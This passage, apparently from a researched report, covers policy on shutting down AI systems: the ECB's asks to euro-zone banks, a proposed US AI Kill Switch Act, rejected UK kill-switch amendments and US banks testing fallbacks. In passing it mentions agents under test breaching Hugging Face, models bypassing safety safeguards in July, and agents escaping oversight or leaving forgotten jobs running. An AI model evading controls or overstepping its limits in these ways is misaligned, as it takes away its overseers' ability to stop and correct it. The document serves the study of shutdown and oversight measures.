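In October 2026, supervisors began asking about AI more directly. Vesti.bg's *Страх от ИИ удар по банките*, a Bulgarian account of a Reuters report, describes the European Central Bank urging euro-zone banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, so that they can shut systems down and restart them in a controlled way. One source said some banks still had significant gaps. British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to consider recovery systems completely separate from their main technology. Such systems are expensive to build and maintain. US regulators were asking banks how they could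 stop autonomous agents, but hadn't set specific requirements.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the US, Representative Ted Lieu's proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI providers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and cut off users. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. A company could ask the department to reconsider, but would have to comply in the meantime.

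The bill would require the department, when it writes the rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It would also have to consider milder measures than a stop, such as slowing a system down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. But the department could decide not to require a backup. Customers would get notice of an order only "to the extent practicable", so the payments company could still lose its model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

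TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face breach in support of the bill. But the bill's definition of an incident excludes structured testing, so it is unclear whether a breach by agents under test would count. The bill was introduced in the House on July 23, according to US Congress records, and will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

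#### Britain's rejected kill switch

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would have given ministers a similar power to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during a catastrophic emergency. It would also have required data centres to hold regular exercises and, after a shutdown, to investigate what went wrong before restarting.

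These exercises would have tested whether a data centre could receive a shutdown order and carry it out safely, but not necessarily whether a hospital could work without the AI system. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that on June 16 MPs also considered a clause that came closer to testing this. It would have required essential services to regularly test the resilience of their own systems and document the results.

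In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a kill switch in the House of Lords, and the government rejected the idea on September 11. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), a spokesperson said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK wouldn't prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government also said that companies are responsible for making their products safe and that any further measures would have to be proportionate.

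The government objected mainly that a kill switch wouldn't work well enough, not that it would cost too much. That objection is fair for a national switch aimed at models running abroad, but weaker against requiring British hospitals and utilities to prepare for losing an AI system. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reports the related criticism that Britain also needs to reduce its reliance on foreign technology.

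The government proposed a narrower amendment on October 19 to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. MPs debated the bill again on November 24. Miller's *Cyber security* explains that the bill's new clause lets the government collect information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, objects that reporting a near miss remains voluntary. A company whose drill uncovered a forgotten job sending emails would therefore probably not have to report it.

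### What US banks are testing

Some US banks have begun testing their fallbacks, though no specific rule requires it. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that after the July incidents at OpenAI, several large and mid-sized banks set up teams to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Four sources said banks were reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty or hijacked agent and identify any processes it had created.

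One source said banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can disrupt operations. Banks are limiting how long agents can run and how much work each can do, which should make the agents easier to replace.

Only one anonymous source described the backup tests, and Reuters gives no results from them. The tests may be full drills with the agents switched off, or only checks that the backup software starts. A backup for fraud detection could start properly and still leave the bank with far more alerts than its staff can review in a day.
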